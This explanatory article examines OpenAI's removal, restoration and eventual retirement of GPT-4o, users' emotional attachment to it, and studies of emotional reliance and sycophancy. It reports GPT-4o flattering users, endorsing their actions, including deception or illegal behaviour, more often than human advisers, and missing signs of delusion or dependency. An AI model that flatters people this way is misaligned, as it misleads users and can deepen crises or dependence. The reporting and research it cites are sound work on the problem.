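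In the days after the launch, Altman wrote on X that people's attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger" than to earlier technology. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* also quoted him as saying it was a mistake to suddenly remove models people depended on in their work. He thought many people were using ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach, whether or not they saw it that way.

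In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, Heath asked Turley whether the reaction had surprised him. Turley said that OpenAI had long worried that people might rely too heavily on AI, but he was surprised that they felt so strongly about one model's personality rather than ChatGPT as a whole. He had also thought that GPT-5 fixed much of what people disliked about GPT-4o.

Turley called it "a miss" not to have kept GPT-4o available, at least for a while. He said OpenAI had removed it because most users found it confusing to choose between models, not to save money. The company had kept the old models for Pro subscribers, who pay $200 a month, without realizing how many people on cheaper plans also cared which model they used. He said it would warn users before retiring GPT-4o in future, as it already warned businesses and developers. Turley gave no date for retiring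 it, and said he would love to keep the model unless there was a major reason to remove it.

Heath read Turley some Reddit comments about lost friends. Turley replied that people calling ChatGPT their "only and best friend" was a side effect, not something he had wanted to build. He added that OpenAI had no particular incentive to maximize the time people spent in ChatGPT, because it made its money from subscriptions. That is only partly reassuring, because a subscription business also gains when customers feel unable to leave, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for people who paid.

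### Field's questions to Kashmir Hill

The Verge's *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis* (2025) is Field's interview with Kashmir Hill, released on 18 September. Hill had spent much of the year reporting on people who developed delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT, and on a 16-year-old who died by suicide after confiding in the chatbot for months.

Field brought up Turley's surprise and asked Hill whether she believed companies when they said such things. She also asked whether they had built their products with "growth hacking and engagement tactics in mind". The surprise could be sincere even if they had, since a company might try hard to keep people coming back and still not foresee that they would grieve for a model.

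Hill pointed out that OpenAI had withdrawn an update in April for being too sycophantic, so it knew about the problem. She thought ordinary GPT-4o was sycophantic too, partly because people rate chatbots' answers during training and like being told they are brilliant. "So if they are surprised, it surprises me," she said. She suggested that OpenAI might not have been looking closely at the people who used ChatGPT for eight hours a day.

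Her answer explains how a chatbot could become flattering without anyone intending it, but gives less support to the idea that OpenAI wanted flattery to keep people engaged. Hill's own investigation that November came closer to supporting that idea. It found that the rate at which users returned had become an important measure inside the company.

Hill also described GPT-4o as a link between the cases she had covered. But it was ChatGPT's default model for most of that period, so it would probably have appeared in most of the cases even if other models were just as risky.

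Later in the conversation, Hill mentioned a person who had compared GPT-4o to a car without seatbelts and wondered why it was still available. Field said that OpenAI had restored it for a very vocal minority. She said the company was trying to listen to its users, "but at what cost is my question".

Hill told Field that making a chatbot livelier and more personable may also make it less safe. For an earlier story, Hill had let chatbots make all her decisions for a week. Anthropic's Claude told her this was a bad idea, while ChatGPT was more fun and had more personality.

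### Did OpenAI have reason to expect the reaction?

OpenAI had studied emotional attachment well before the launch. In spring 2025, its researchers and a team from the MIT Media Lab published the results of a survey, an analysis of conversations and a month-long trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that 4,076 users of ChatGPT's voice mode answered the survey in November 2024. Some questions were about whether they would be upset if they lost access to ChatGPT for a time or if its "personality" changed significantly. Both the heaviest users and a random sample of other users seemed sensitive to changes in voice or personality, but only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend.

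The researchers also used automated classifiers to search conversations for emotional signs, including distress when the chatbot was unavailable. Among about 6,000 heavy users, most showed any given sign rarely or never. A small number showed some signs in more than half of their conversations.

In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to text or one of two voice personalities, and to personal, practical or open-ended conversations. By the end, the people who used ChatGPT most had become more emotionally dependent on it and socialized less. But the researchers set only a minimum of five minutes' use a day, so people who were becoming more dependent for other reasons may have used it more. Everyone in the trial had ChatGPT, so the trial could not show how they would have fared without it.

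Nine months before it removed GPT-4o, OpenAI had surveyed users on how they would feel about a similar change. The survey was an imperfect warning because the respondents were volunteers who used voice mode and the question was about ChatGPT's personality in general. But it still makes any broad claim of surprise hard to accept.

Turley's claim was narrower and more believable. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration. OpenAI probably wouldn't have made that joke if it had expected users to feel real grief.

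OpenAI had done little with its research, which is harder to defend. On 2 May, it admitted that its work on emotional reliance was not yet part of the process for releasing models. It had also noticed people using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier. It did not announce until October, after GPT-5 had come out, that emotional reliance would join its standard safety tests.

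Shortly before the launch, OpenAI also acknowledged, in a passage Willison quoted, that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". OpenAI therefore had reason to think that some users depended on the model, but it didn't warn them before they lost access.

### How many people show signs of emotional reliance?

Hill told Field that she next wanted to find out how big the problem was, and that part of the answer was probably in the companies' own data. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, gave some estimates.

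| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs) |

If 800 million people use ChatGPT in a week, 0.15% of them is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000. Adding the rows together would count some people twice, because one person can show several signs.

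OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance requires some harm, such as attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A person who enjoyed GPT-4o's company and still had a full life would not count. The estimate also covers all ChatGPT users, most of whom had no access to GPT-4o by then, so it doesn't show how common reliance was among the people who had fought to keep that model.

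Rare conditions are hard to count. OpenAI compared its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If such a test were right 99% of the time, then among a million people it would identify 99 of the 100 who are ill, but it would also flag 9,999 healthy people, so only about 1% of those flagged would have the disease. OpenAI said it had to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and that its estimates might change materially. It gave no error rates for its own system. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

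OpenAI also asked clinicians to compare GPT-4o's answers with those of an updated GPT-5. GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable answers when users showed signs of emotional reliance, 39% fewer in other mental health conversations and 52% fewer in conversations about self-harm and suicide. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and the percentages do not describe everyday use because the conversations were deliberately difficult. But they partly answer Field's question about cost, since paying users could still choose GPT-4o.

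The warmer version of GPT-5 from 15 August also did poorly on an automated test of difficult conversations about emotional reliance. Only 50% of its answers met OpenAI's standards, compared with 97% for the October version. OpenAI gave no score for the colder version it launched on 7 August, so outsiders can't tell whether the added warmth lowered the score.

By then OpenAI had also limited users' ability to choose GPT-4o. In September it began testing a system that could move sensitive or emotional messages to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, even if the user had picked a different one. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Turley said the switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The system may have made it safer to keep GPT-4o available, but people who valued the model for emotional conversations could no longer count on it to answer them.

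### What does flattering advice do to people?

Sycophancy may also affect people who are neither in crisis nor especially attached to a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 AI models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal behavior. In the study's three experiments, with 2,405 participants, people were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it after a single exchange with a sycophantic model.

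An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had sided with them. They read either a reply that supported them or one that agreed with Reddit. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

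| Effect of the sycophantic replies, on seven-point scales | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality in both experiments and were more willing to use the model again. This supports Hill's point that people reward agreement. It also suggests that a company could harm its users by giving them the answers they rate most highly.

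The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologized. The researchers chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. The "dependence" in the title means trusting the model and being willing to return to it after one conversation, which is much milder than what OpenAI means by emotional reliance.

The researchers also tested whether a friendly tone was to blame. Lee told the Associated Press that giving the same advice in a more neutral tone "made no difference" (O'Brien, 2026, *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’*). Making ChatGPT colder would therefore not be enough to stop its sycophantic advice. This result is compatible with the Oxford experiments on warmth, because training those models to sound warmer also changed what they told people.

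### Why did people want GPT-4o back?

Many of the protesters had reasons largely unrelated to flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, 27% described an emotional bond with it, and about 6% did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few prolific users could have strongly affected these figures.

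One person called GPT-4o a partner in their creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. Others had spent a long time learning how to get good results from it and found GPT-5 less creative. A new model that scores higher on tests can still be worse for someone whose working habits depend on the old one.

For other users, the loss was personal. One had a companion called Rui and wrote that "without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another wished they had been able to say goodbye. Several said the model had comforted them through depression or anxiety. Their posts are good evidence of what GPT-4o meant to them, but not of whether it improved their health. Hill told Field that therapists saw some value in using a chatbot as an interactive journal, but researchers had found that chatbots could make a real crisis worse.

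Many people also resented having no choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai found that 16 of the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" (52%) also made demands about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Thirty-one posts is a very small sample, but the complaint makes sense because someone could object to a forced change even if the new model were better in every way. OpenAI could have met much of that objection by giving notice and leaving both models available for a time.

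The protest continued long after GPT-4o's return. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used an AI model to sort them by subject. People wrote about access to GPT-4o, changes in its behavior, whether its replacements were adequate and how OpenAI made decisions. People who post under that hashtag mostly want to keep the model, so the collection can't show how many ChatGPT users agreed with them.

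### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The 15 days' notice fulfilled Turley's promise of a warning, but it was hardly the "plenty of notice" Altman had promised, especially for people who had built their work around the model.

OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and newer models now offered what people had liked about it. The company said feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that people could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

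The 0.1% figure makes GPT-4o look less popular than it was among people who could choose it. Free users had no access, and subscribers at first had to turn on a setting to see it. If 5% of users had paid plans, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. These users were still a small minority, and OpenAI had to pay to keep the model running.

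OpenAI did not give safety as a reason in the announcement, although its clinicians had judged GPT-4o's answers worse than GPT-5's in sensitive conversations. Wu reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff who uses the name Roon had called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in a November 2025 post, since deleted, and hoped it would die soon.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own replacements before the deadline. Developers could still use GPT-4o, but on 17 February OpenAI withdrew the version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. According to Wu, the newest fixed version still available to developers dated from November 2024. A homemade chatbot based on it might not behave like the GPT-4o its users had lost.

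Field does not appear to have covered GPT-4o's retirement. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company also removed GPT-5.1, the subject of her November report, from ChatGPT. It did so on 11 March 2026, less than four months after the model's release.
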